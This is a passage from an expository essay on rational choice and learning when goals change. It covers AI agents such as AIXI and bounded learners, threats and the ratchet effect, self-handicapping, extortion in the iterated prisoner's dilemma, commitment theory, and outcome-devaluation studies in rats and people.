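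Optimism gives these agents a reason to explore without acting at random. Many practical algorithms instead take a random action a small fraction of the time. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) points out that Sunehag and Hutter's axioms classify such algorithms as irrational.

### Agents that consider every computable environment

Hutter had earlier described an ideal learner, AIXI, that needs no list of possible environments because it considers every environment a computer program could generate. It gives simpler programs higher initial probabilities and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. It then chooses actions to maximise expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it shows what learning might look like without limits on computation. Later versions replace the reward with a utility function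 over whole histories.

Agents that maximise reward and agents that maximise a utility function over histories can both have context-dependent goals, but they treat a change of goal differently. For a reward maximiser, a change in what earns reward is just another fact about its environment. Suppose its reward is the number of dollars it gets divided by 80, and a tip would change this to a reward of 1 for reaching $80 and 0 otherwise. It would refuse the tip, because it expects a reward of 0.75 without it and 0.5 with it. If the new reward for reaching $80 were 2, it would expect 1 with the tip and would accept, because it chooses whichever goal gives the higher expected reward, even if it expects fewer dollars. An agent whose utility function values histories by the dollars in them would refuse in both cases, because it compares an expected $60 without the tip to an expected $40 with it,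 regardless of how highly its later self would rate the result.

Daniel Dewey proposed a third kind of agent in *Learning What to Value* (2011). It is unsure which of several utility functions is correct and treats its history as evidence about which one is. For this agent, a change of goal is like John's phone call, and the agent has reason to find out more. The designer must still supply the rule that connects evidence to utility functions, and that rule does not change. A poor rule might count the tip itself as evidence that only $80 matters.

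None of these agents is certain to discover its context. An agent that updates its probabilities will usually come to predict the results of what it does, but it may never learn what would have followed from actions it avoids. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some initial probabilities make disaster seem so likely if AIXI leaves a fixed policy that it never does. If John starts out nearly certain that phoning his friend would end the friendship, he will not phone and will never find out that he was wrong. Good's theorem does not help him, because it assumes that getting information does no harm, and he expects phoning to end the friendship.

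### Learning with limited computing power

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, drops the assumption that an agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. For each one, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers hypotheses, which are efficient programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward.

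The theory requires that, in the long run, the agent not overestimate its rewards on average. The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, unless the rewards from following its recommendations fall further and further short of its predictions. Together, these requirements force the agent to learn. If a hypothesis's predictions hold up, the agent cannot reject it, so the agent has to raise its own estimates to match. It must then earn that much, or it would be overestimating.

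Suppose John's friend has a sofa free every other night. A simple program that advises John based on the date would give him an average utility of 0.825, the same as phoning first, compared with 0.8 for always gambling. If we divide these figures by 1.2 to fit the scale, a hypothesis that promises slightly less than this program delivers will keep its promises, so John must eventually do at least that well. He can do this using only the date, without knowing that the sofa is the reason.

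The guarantee covers any context that an efficient program can recognise, but only in the long run. If John's goal changed permanently on the thousandth night, he could choose badly for years afterwards and still meet both demands. The theory also evaluates each decision by its own reward, so if John listened to a tip tonight that made him a worse earner tomorrow, the later loss would not count against that decision. And since the rewards come from outside, the theory provides no way to judge whether a new rule for assigning them is an improvement.

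### Learners that choose their own goals

So far, the learner's goals have come from a designer or had no stated source. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how a learner could choose its own goals. His agent selects a state as its goal and gives itself a reward of 1 in that state and 0 in any other. It chooses among possible goals with a "subjective function", which depends on features of the agent itself.

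The function he proposes is expected prediction error, the total by which the agent expects its results to exceed its predictions. At each step, the prediction error is

reward now + γ × estimated value of the next state − estimated value of this state

When we discount these errors and add them up, each later estimate is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The sum is the goal's true value minus the agent's initial estimate of it. The agent is therefore attracted to goals that will turn out better than it now predicts. Gershman also allows a mixture, true value − (1 − α) × estimate, where a higher α gives more weight to value itself. The numbers below are illustrative.

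| Goal | True value | Estimate | Score if α = 0 | Score if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie shoelaces | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Juggle three balls | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Juggle seven balls | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |

With α at 0, the agent practises with three balls until its estimate catches up, then moves on. With α above 0.4, it keeps tying its shoelaces. Gershman leaves open which settings work well and whether the method can handle very large numbers of goals.

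Losing interest in a goal after mastering it makes sense for juggling but not for finding somewhere to sleep. If John were an agent of this kind with α at 0, he would stop wanting a bed once he could reliably get one. A larger α would reduce the problem but also make him less adventurous.

This kind of agent may also refuse free evidence. If its estimate is too high, it expects to be disappointed, so it will avoid finding out. Gershman thinks this may help explain why people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate the danger, often avoid genetic tests. But the proposal can motivate only a learner whose estimates lag behind what it could have predicted. If an agent's estimates already satisfy reflection, they equal the average of what it expects to discover, so its expected prediction error is zero for every goal.

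Gershman accepts that a theorist could redescribe his agent as having one fixed reward function over a larger set of states that included its current goal. He prefers two levels partly because the agent has a much smaller problem to solve once it has chosen a goal. He also thinks two levels better describe decisions such as having a baby, which can change what a person finds rewarding. But the subjective function stays the same throughout, so the agent still has a fixed standard for choosing its goals.

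### When the goal determines what the learner notices

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent describes the world the same way before and after it learns. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that a learner's description of the world depends on its goals. Someone crossing a road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to notice which taxis are free.

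A goal can be defined as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Two distributions belong to the same "telic state" if the goal ranks them equally. Suppose someone can walk to the park by six routes. If she only wants to get there, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café belong to one telic state and the rest belong to another.

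The definition fits context-dependent goals well, but it creates a problem for learning. When John wants dollars, $0, $60 and $80 are three different results. When he wants only to reach $80, $0 and $60 are the same result. If he recorded only whether he reached $80 each night for a hundred nights, he would know how often he had succeeded but not how much he had earned on the nights he failed. If he then went back to wanting dollars, he could not use those records. An agent whose goals may change therefore has a reason to remember details that do not matter to its present goal.

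In an earlier paper, *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) used the idea to infer goals from the behaviour of rats. After smelling an odour, the rats poked their noses into one of two wells, which differed in how much sugary liquid they gave and how soon. The goals that best fitted the rats' behaviour put significantly more weight on larger amounts and shorter delays than the goals fitted to simulated rats that chose at random, but not on one side over the other. This shows that the method can recover sensible goals from a short list of candidates, but because the analysis fitted a single goal to each animal, it does not show that a rat's representation of the task changes when its goal does.

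Amir and colleagues also use telic states to explain how an agent might choose a goal. Like Kim, they have to stop a regress in which choosing a goal always requires a further goal. They suggest that an agent should prefer goals whose telic states it can reach by changing its policy a limited amount at a time, since being able to reach them is useful whatever the agent wants. In their example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to finish in a region on the right and avoid one on the left. When they move the centre of the right-hand region from 2 to 2.5, reaching it requires too large a policy change to make at once. Their algorithm adds an intermediate goal, and from there the agent can reach the region.

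This test works well for dividing up a hard goal, but less well for choosing between different goals. John might be able to achieve both of his goals, and then the test would not favour either. Amir and colleagues hope it can also help people decide whether to have experiences that would transform their preferences, such as becoming a parent, because they could compare the ways of seeing the world that each choice would give them. They would still have to decide whether a simple and manageable view of the world was worth having if it left out things they now care about.

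### Measuring rationality after the reward changes

Qian and colleagues try to measure how rational a trained agent is once it is in use. They define an action as perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the environment where the agent is now acting. The loss from any other action is the difference between its value and that highest value, and an agent's "rational value risk" is the expected sum of these losses over an episode. They prove an upper bound on how far the risk in use can differ from the average loss in training. The bound rises with the difference between the training environment and the environment of use, and with the complexity of the value functions the agent could learn.

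Their experiments used a standard learning algorithm on two simple tasks, driving a taxi and walking along a cliff. During training, but not afterwards, they sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. The more often they did this, the larger the gap between training and use. At the best setting, penalising large weights in the agent's network reduced the gap from about 35 to 15 in the taxi task and from about 207 to 150 in the cliff task. All these experiments changed how the environment behaved, but not the reward.

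For a change of reward, they offer only a theorem. If the reward for each step changes by at most φ, the theorem's limit on the total loss in an episode rises by H(H + 1)φ, where H is the number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total loss can never exceed H(H + 1)/2. Once φ reaches 0.5, the extra term alone is at least as large as this maximum, and the limit no longer rules anything out.

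John's change of goal is larger than that. If $80 has a reward of 1, the reward for taking $60 falls from 0.75 to 0. With one decision, the extra term is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, which is more than the largest possible gap of 1. An agent trained to collect dollars takes the $60, which is rational in training. If only reaching $80 counts when the agent is in use, the gamble would have succeeded half the time, so the actual gap is 0.5. By this measure the agent has become less rational without changing what it does, and the measure depends on someone having already decided which reward function is the true one.

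## When a threat makes it irrational to improve a routine

A threat can make an action the wrong choice because the agent has become good at it. This differs from John's case, where a well-practised action became the wrong choice because his goal changed.

Suppose a worker makes 100 units a day by her usual method and earns 10. A new method would let her make 110 and earn 12. Someone then threatens to do her a harm worth 50, in the same units as her pay, if her output passes 105. If p is the probability that he will carry out the threat, the new method changes her expected utility by

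2 − 50p

This is positive only if p is below 0.04, so the threat doesn't have to be very believable. If she thinks there is a 1-in-20 chance that he means it, she should go on making 100 units.

Now suppose the threat holds on 10% of days, and on those days he always carries it out if she passes 105. The table compares three policies with never using the new method.

| Policy | Safe day (0.9) | Threatened day (0.1) | Average gain per day |
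|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the new method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always use it | 2 | −48 | −3 |
| Use it only on safe days | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |

To follow the best policy, she has to know what kind of day it is, but a rough sign may be enough, such as whether the man's car is outside the factory. If the sign is accurate 90% of the time on both kinds of day, she can use the new method whenever the car is absent and gain an average of 1.14. But if it is accurate less than about 73% of the time, the chance of a threat is above 4% even when the car is absent, and she should ignore the sign and keep to 100 units.

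Learning by trial is harmful, because each mistake brings a harm of 50. If she tries the new method for 20 days, she can expect to lose 60 overall. There is also a 12% chance that none of those days is threatened, and she may then wrongly conclude that the threat is empty. Even if she learned from the trial to recognise threatened days perfectly, she would need 34 more days to make up the loss. She could instead give up the new method after the first harm, but then she might never discover that the threat had ended. Threats are in one way easier to learn about than other dangers, because the person making a threat wants her to know about it, but he also has a reason to exaggerate it.

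The example is consistent with a theory that measures learning by expected utility, because such a theory does not require the worker's output to rise. Good's theorem also correctly implies that she should look for the car if looking is free and changes nothing else. The example is a problem for anyone who equates learning with getting better at a routine. A reinforcement learner rewarded for each unit would increase its output past 105. If its reward were instead the worker's pay minus any harm, it could learn to limit its output, provided its state recorded whether the threat was in force.

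The worker's utilities are the same every day, and only her beliefs about the threat change, so a defender of expected utility can treat the case like John's uncertainty about the sofa. Krantz and Kunreuther would expect the threat to make safety an active goal, and their threshold rule can lead to a different choice than expected utility does. If she is content with a 95% chance of avoiding harm, she will use the new method when p is 0.045, even though this leaves her 0.25 worse off on average. For Bratman, a serious threat is a good reason to reconsider even a settled plan to raise output. On Kim's view, not using the new method is irrational relative to the goal of making as many units as possible, but a worker who adopted that goal without considering the threat would be myopic.

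### Skill and output

The threat applies only to what the worker actually produces, so she can learn the new method without triggering it. With that method, she could make 100 units in about 91% of the time they take her now, saving 44 minutes in an eight-hour day. Even if the threat holds every day, learning the method can be worthwhile if she values the time saved more than the effort of learning and doesn't use that time to make more units.

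She may also be able to raise her output a little. If her pay rises evenly with output and she can stop at exactly 105 units, she can safely earn 11. The last five units would then add only 1 to her pay, so she should risk making them only if p is below 0.02.

Sometimes she cannot safely improve her skill, even if she plans to keep her output down. The only way to practise may be to make 110 units, or the man may intend to harm anyone he sees practising. Practice can also speed her up without her noticing. If her output rises by one unit a week, she will pass 105 in the sixth week unless she takes care to work slowly.

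A penalty for doing well is one reason to stop improving a routine. The table lists three others that are easy to confuse with it.

| Situation | Example | What extra output does |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | There is a gas leak in the factory | Has no effect on the danger |
| Penalty on doing well | Someone will harm the worker if she passes 105 units | Brings about the harm |
| Rising standard | The employer raises her target when she beats it | Makes later pay harder to earn |
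| Extortion | Someone takes three quarters of anything she adds | Benefits her, but benefits the extortioner more |

All four views agree that when there is a gas leak, the worker should leave whether she is making 100 units or 110. Learning of the leak changes her beliefs and makes getting out her active goal. The difficulty comes afterwards, when she interprets the day's results. Suppose she tries the new method for five days, earning 12 on four of them and nothing on the day of the leak. Her average is 9.6, less than the 10 she used to earn. If she records only her pay, she will go back to the old method because of an accident unrelated to either method.

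### Standards that rise with performance

Workers may have good reason to threaten a colleague who produces too much if they expect their employer to demand the same from everyone. In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), the sociologist Donald Roy reported on a shop that paid its machine operators by the piece. He observed the operators as a participant and found that they restricted production daily. One of several ways they did this was to keep to an agreed ceiling, or "bogey", because they worried about what the employer would do if they earned too much. Another was goldbricking, or loafing on jobs that they thought paid too little to be worth the effort.

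Economists call the first of these worries the ratchet effect. Workers restrict their output because they expect high output to lead to higher standards later. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* traces the idea to studies of Soviet planning, where a factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one in later years. In *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980), Weitzman modelled this as a multi-period problem in which an enterprise weighs a higher reward now against higher targets later.

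The effect can be strong. For example, suppose the worker earns 10 for meeting her target, plus or minus 0.2 for each unit above or below it. Each day, her employer moves the target halfway towards her output from the day before. She makes 110 units on the first day and 100 on every later day.

| Day | Target | Output | Pay | Difference from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 12 | +2 |
| 2 | 105 | 100 | 9 | −1 |
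| 3 | 102.5 | 100 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 101.25 | 100 | 9.75 | −0.25 |

The losses keep halving and eventually add up to 2, exactly what she gained on the first day. She therefore benefits from one good day only if she cares less about later pay than earlier pay or expects to leave before the losses occur.

If she makes 110 units every day, her extra pay is 2, then 1, then 0.5, and so on, totaling 4. After that, she earns about 10 a day for 110 units. If the extra effort is as bad for her as losing 0.5 a day in pay, she is worse off by the eighth day than if she had never sped up. If she then went back to 100 units, she would lose almost 4 more in pay while the target came down.

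This case is hard for theories that judge each decision by its own reward, such as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded learners. Once the target has reached 110, making 110 units is worth 9.5 today after effort, and making 100 is worth only 8. An agent that compares these figures every morning will make 110 forever, although always making 100 would have been worth 10 a day. Expected-utility theory gives the right answer if the agent evaluates whole strategies. Bratman's view is also somewhat plausible here, because someone who has decided to keep to 100 is tempted every day to earn an extra 1.5. On Kim's view, making 110 is rational relative to today's pay and irrational relative to the year's, so the worker has to choose a goal that covers many days before she can sensibly choose her output for any one day.

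The worker's output is evidence of what she can do, so it changes the employer's beliefs, even though her own goals need not change. Bhaskar studies the ratchet effect as a problem of learning, and notes that it also arises in capitalist firms. For instance, when a firm installs new equipment and nobody yet knows what it can do, the first month's output will influence what everyone expects from it. His impossibility result is that no pay scheme can induce a level of effort between the lowest and the highest possible.

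The ratchet effect is hard to measure in real workplaces because an observer can see how much people produce but not how much they could have produced. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) makes this point and so uses a laboratory experiment in which people do real work. A target that rises after a good year is not enough evidence of a ratchet effect, because the worker's ability may have risen more, making the new target easier to meet than the old one. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), found substantial ratchet effects in the laboratory when there was no competition in the labour market, but almost none when either employers or workers had to compete. This makes sense if a worker who can move to another employer has less to fear from showing what she can do.

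### Making failure harder to interpret

Workers who fear a ratchet hide their ability. Psychologists use the term self-handicapping for a different case, in which people make a task harder for themselves to hide their lack of ability. For example, a student may put off studying until the night before an exam so that she can blame a poor mark on tiredness.

Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg (2026), in *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*, describe a person who wants both to succeed and to look competent. The value of choosing a particular handicap is

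w × (how competent she can expect to look) + (1 − w) × (her chance of success)

where w is the weight she gives to appearances. She has to choose before she knows whether she will succeed. A handicap lowers her chance of success, but it also makes failure weaker evidence of incompetence and success stronger evidence of competence.

They tested the theory on 400 people with stories about a game show. Each contestant answered 20 general-knowledge questions and needed at least 8 correct answers to pass. Before seeing the questions, a contestant could choose to have the judges count only 10 of the answers, picked at random, and would then need at least 8 of those 10 to be correct. This handicap does not reduce effort, because the contestant must answer all 20 questions either way. If each answer has the same independent chance of being right, the chances of passing are roughly as follows.

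| Accuracy | All 20 answers count | Only 10 count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 87% | 5% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 93% |

The handicap barely changes the chances of very weak and very strong contestants, but it ruins the chances of someone in the middle. Accordingly, participants were more likely to choose the handicap for contestants who were very incompetent or very competent than for those who were just good enough. Xiang and colleagues also considered a simpler theory, that people handicap themselves only to conceal low ability, but the choices for strong contestants are evidence against it.

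Participants also judged contestants, both before and after learning that contestants could choose a handicap. A handicap improved their opinion of a contestant who failed, but less so when they knew the handicap might have been deliberate. Because participants chose for imaginary contestants, the experiments are better evidence that people understand the strategy than of how often people use it when their own reputation is at stake.

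A single utility function covers both of the contestant's goals, which supports the view that expected utility can accommodate such behaviour. But the theory takes w as given, and Krantz and Kunreuther would want to know why looking competent matters so much more in an examination hall than at home. Over a longer period, the two goals can conflict badly, because a student who keeps avoiding preparation to protect her reputation for ability ends up less able. Xiang and colleagues cite studies in which students who handicapped themselves performed worse over time.

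### Extortion

In the cases so far, the agent eventually loses something by doing better. Under extortion, improving does benefit the agent, but it benefits someone else more. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a mathematical form of extortion that needs no explicit threat.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, no matter what the other does, but in a repeated game each can respond to how the other has played.

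Suppose an extortioner plays against a learner and wants its own average score to exceed 1 by three times as much as the learner's does. It can enforce this by cooperating in each round with the probability in the last column, which depends only on the previous round. The balance is (extortioner's score − 1) − 3 × (learner's score − 1).

| Last round | Extortioner's score | Learner's score | Balance | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
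|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson use determinants to prove that this works, but there is a shorter argument. After both players cooperate, the extortioner's chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. After only the learner cooperates, it rises from 0 to 7/26. In every row, the change is the balance divided by 26. The chance stays between 0 and 1, so the changes average zero over a long game. The balance therefore averages zero too, whatever the learner does.

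If the learner always defects, both players soon score 1 in every round. If the learner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. The learner then averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73. These are the highest average scores either can reach under this strategy. Switching from always defecting to always cooperating therefore raises the learner's average by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73.

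Press and Dyson simulated a learner that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy to raise its own score, against an extortioner that demanded five times the learner's gain. In all ten runs they show, and in many more that they tried, the learner ended up with about 1.59 and the extortioner with 3.94, though they did not prove that this always happens. They proved that remembering more of the game would not help the learner. There is a limit to how much the extortioner can demand, because the learner's best score approaches 1 as the multiple grows, which leaves the learner with almost no reason to cooperate.

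If the extortioner will never change its strategy and the learner cares only about its own score, it is rational for the learner to improve by cooperating, because it then scores 1.91 a round instead of 1. Improving may be irrational if refusing to cooperate could persuade the extortioner to accept equal scores of 3. The learner loses 0.91 a round by refusing and would gain 1.09 a round if it succeeded, so five rounds of equal scores would make up for six rounds of refusal.

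A learner that only adjusts its behaviour to raise its score cannot make this calculation. It would have to recognise that the other player could change strategy in response, which Press and Dyson call having a theory of mind. The game then resembles an ultimatum, in which one side proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer at a cost to both. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to what the other player does.

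### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 German students play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they encouraged cooperation but never outscored their partner on average. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory predicts, but people cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

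In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program. Against the most extortionate program, cooperating 10% less cost a player about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as costly punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the participants said equality had influenced their decisions. They doubt that people had too little time to learn, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives to cooperate.

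Time did matter in a later experiment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play either 60 or 500 rounds, and told only some of them that their opponent was a computer. The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only against students who played 500 rounds and knew they faced a computer, averaging 2.943 a round compared with 2.263. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred.

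The students' incentives were the same whether or not they knew about the computer, so this experiment bears on whether beliefs or goals change. They may have believed that refusing was pointless because it would not change how a program behaved. Or fairness may have stopped being an active goal, because they did not mind a machine earning more than they did. Expected utility can represent either explanation, but the two imply different behaviour towards a person known to follow a fixed rule. Someone who refuses in order to change the other player's behaviour should give in to that person, while someone who minds unfairness may go on refusing. Wang and colleagues leave open how people would respond to such an opponent.

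People also try extortion themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, attempts at extortion caused cooperation to break down.

Refusing to cooperate with extortioners does not always make them more cooperative. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players could win a €10 bonus for being competitive. Before the bonus, extortionate players earned less than generous ones because their partners often defected in response. Yet they did not become more cooperative over the game, and with the bonus included, extortion paid. Refusal works even less well against someone who can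 find another partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, extortionate players who could replace their partners earned an average of 27.1 cents, while their partners earned 16.1. Players with the same power who did not use extortion earned 22.1.

### Planning to refuse

Refusing might work better if the agent decided on it beforehand and made sure everyone knew. Suppose the threatened worker resolves to make 110 units every day, whatever anyone threatens. If threats still come on a fraction t of days, she gains an average of 2 − 50t a day. Giving in on threatened days gets her 1.8, so refusing is better only if t is below 0.004. Her resolve therefore has to prevent more than 96% of the threats. If it prevents 99%, she gains 1.95 a day.

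But on one day in a thousand, the man will threaten her anyway. If she keeps her resolution that day, she will be 48 worse off than if she gives in. If she should maximise expected utility in each choice, she should give in. As in the toxin puzzle, she then cannot sincerely intend to refuse, and if the man knows this, she cannot deter him.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to solve this problem twice. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2013) explains both attempts with the example of a country that can make a nuclear attack less likely only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If an attack comes anyway, retaliation will only add to the harm the country wants to prevent. The worker is refusing a threat instead of making one, but her problem has the same structure, because she benefits from forming an intention that would hurt her if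 she carried it out.

Under Gauthier's 1984 theory, carrying out an intention is rational if forming it had the highest expected utility, so the worker should refuse and suffer the harm. By 1994, he thought this could not be right. Under his new theory, an agent may carry out an intention only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never formed the intention. If the worker refuses on the day she is threatened, she gets 12 − 50 = −38, whereas without the resolution she would have had 10. The 1994 theory therefore rules out refusing, and therefore also intending to refuse.

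The later theory still allows people to keep many promises, such as a promise to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated because of it. But MacIntosh points out that it forbids some very useful ones. Suppose another player is 80% likely to cooperate first if you commit to cooperating second whatever they do. With the scores used above, this promise is worth an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 1 if both players defect. The theory forbids it because one time in five you would have to cooperate with someone who had defected, and score 0.

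MacIntosh also argues that both of Gauthier's theories undermine themselves. Under each theory, it is rational to adopt a disposition because of its effect on other people. Once those people have acted, it is rational to drop the disposition by the same reasoning.

His own solution is to change the goal. If forming an intention would serve an agent's present aim, it is rational for the agent to first adopt a new aim that carrying out the intention would serve. The worker should come to care more about not giving in to threats than about avoiding the harm. On the threatened day, she will then most want to refuse, so she will have no reason to go back on her resolution.

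This is almost the reverse of the tip that made John care only about reaching $80. His new goal cost him $20 by his old standard, but the worker's new goal gains her 0.15 a day by her old one. MacIntosh's proposal is therefore the clearest case in which an agent can have good reason, by its existing values, to change what it values. Bratman's appeal to later regret would not justify the same refusal, since a worker who kept her old values would probably wish afterwards that she had given in.

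Many philosophers would call it bad faith to adopt an aim for this reason. MacIntosh replies that treating it as irrational leads to contradictions. People also may not be able to come to care about something just because caring would be useful. And the man making the threats can follow the same advice, by coming to care about carrying them out. If each changes aims before learning that the other has, she will refuse, he will harm her, and both will be acting rationally by their new aims.

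The strategy can deter the man only if he observes the worker's character. If he does, even free information can hurt her. Knowing from the car which days were dangerous was worth 1.14 a day when the threats came regardless of what she did. But if he threatens only people who will notice and give in, she may do better if he knows that she never looks. Good's theorem does not apply here, because looking changes how likely the threats are. *Outlearning extortioners* studies a related idea in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where "unbending" strategies can encourage fairness and cooperation from an extortioner that is also learning.

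In a note written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Krantz (2002) takes a different approach to hostile opponents. An intelligent enemy, unlike an earthquake, responds to people's preparations, so careful planning against one kind of attack makes the enemy more likely to choose another. Since Krantz thinks that goals depend on context, he recommends looking for goals that both sides could share and making those active, instead of searching for the best move in a bad game. He gives the example of plans, later abandoned, for Israel and Jordan to develop water resources together.

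This won't help against someone who gains only by doing better than his victim, like the players competing for the €10 bonus. It has a better chance if the people threatening the fast worker are colleagues who fear a higher target, because she also wants the target to stay where it is. If the employer credibly promised not to change it for a year, she could make 110 units a day and her colleagues would have no reason to stop her.

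## How people and animals learn when their goals change

The threatened worker has to recognise that making 110 units is no longer worth what it was. Rats face a simpler version of her problem when a food they work for becomes unpleasant. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation and use it to find out what an animal has learned. A rat that presses a lever to get a particular food should press less as soon as it stops wanting that food, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on.

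### Working for a food that has lost its value

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then repeatedly gave the rats injections that made them ill after eating the pellets, until the rats ate fewer. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever but delivered no pellets. These rats pressed less than others whose illness had not followed the pellets, although pressing had never made any of them ill.

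The test has to be done without food, because otherwise the rats could discover that pressing now led to something nasty. Suppose a press has a 90% chance of producing a pellet, and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. One kind of learner stores only that pressing is worth 9, while another stores the 90% chance and the pellet's value of 10 separately. If illness lowers the pellet's value to −5, the second learner can work out that pressing is now worth −4.5, so it stops. The first keeps pressing because its stored value is still 9.

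Adams and Dickinson's rats behaved like the second learner, as an agent that maximises expected utility would. But both learners could be pursuing the same single currency, so the experiment does not distinguish a fixed currency from goals set by context. It does show that rats can connect an action with a particular outcome, which they must do to adjust when that outcome stops being a goal.

Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call this a habit. A habit saves effort as long as little changes, like the commuter's usual route.

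How much practice it takes to form a habit is unclear even in rats. In *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, Rescorla and Colwill (1985) found that rats with long practice still responded less for a food once it had been devalued. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, and later trained the 16-day group for another 15. Before each test, the rats could eat either the food they had worked for or ordinary chow for an hour. They were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training but not early or late, and long practice cannot explain the early insensitivity.

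*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* studied rats that had learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry. When the rats were no longer hungry, they pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets while not hungry before the test. After longer training, this experience made no difference. A second experiment found that the change depended on how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, rather than on how much they had pressed.

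Being full did not make pellets less of a goal for the rat until it had learned what they were like when it was full. This is a problem for the idea that context simply switches goals on and off, and for the standard theory's assumption that learning leaves utilities unchanged. A defender of the standard theory can reply that the rat is learning a fact about how much it enjoys pellets when full. But then an agent may have to learn its own utilities from experience, separately for each context.

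### Practice and stress in people

Attempts to produce habits in people by the same method have mostly failed. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys to earn two snack foods, then ate one of them until they were full. Those with one day of training pressed less for that food afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing. Three later studies could not reproduce the difference, according to *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026). One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), reports five failures to induce habits.

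In the other two studies, most people kept pressing after only one day of training, and the researchers concluded that habits had formed quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the food because they could eat it later. They therefore used money instead of food, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Among 107 people, three days of training produced no more habit than one day, and most people responded as if they were pursuing a goal. Those who seemed to act from habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

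Another standard test changes what the action does, so that responding prevents a reward instead of producing it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) also failed to detect habits forming with this test in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. However, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* found more habit after longer training, using a game on people's phones. More engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more rewards.

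Stress might also turn goal-directed behaviour into habit, because habits take less thought. Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, had some participants hold a hand in ice-cold water while an experimenter watched. Participants then learned which symbols were more likely to bring them a sip of chocolate milk or orange juice, and afterwards ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. When tested, the stressed participants were less sensitive to the change in the drinks' value to them. A second study found a similar effect when the stress came after the learning.

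In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both studies as exactly as they could, with 80 and 95 people. The ice water raised stress hormones as expected, but stressed and unstressed people made similar choices. However, the unstressed people also ignored the devaluation, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt. This may be because, in the first of the two studies, eating one food had made both drinks less appealing.

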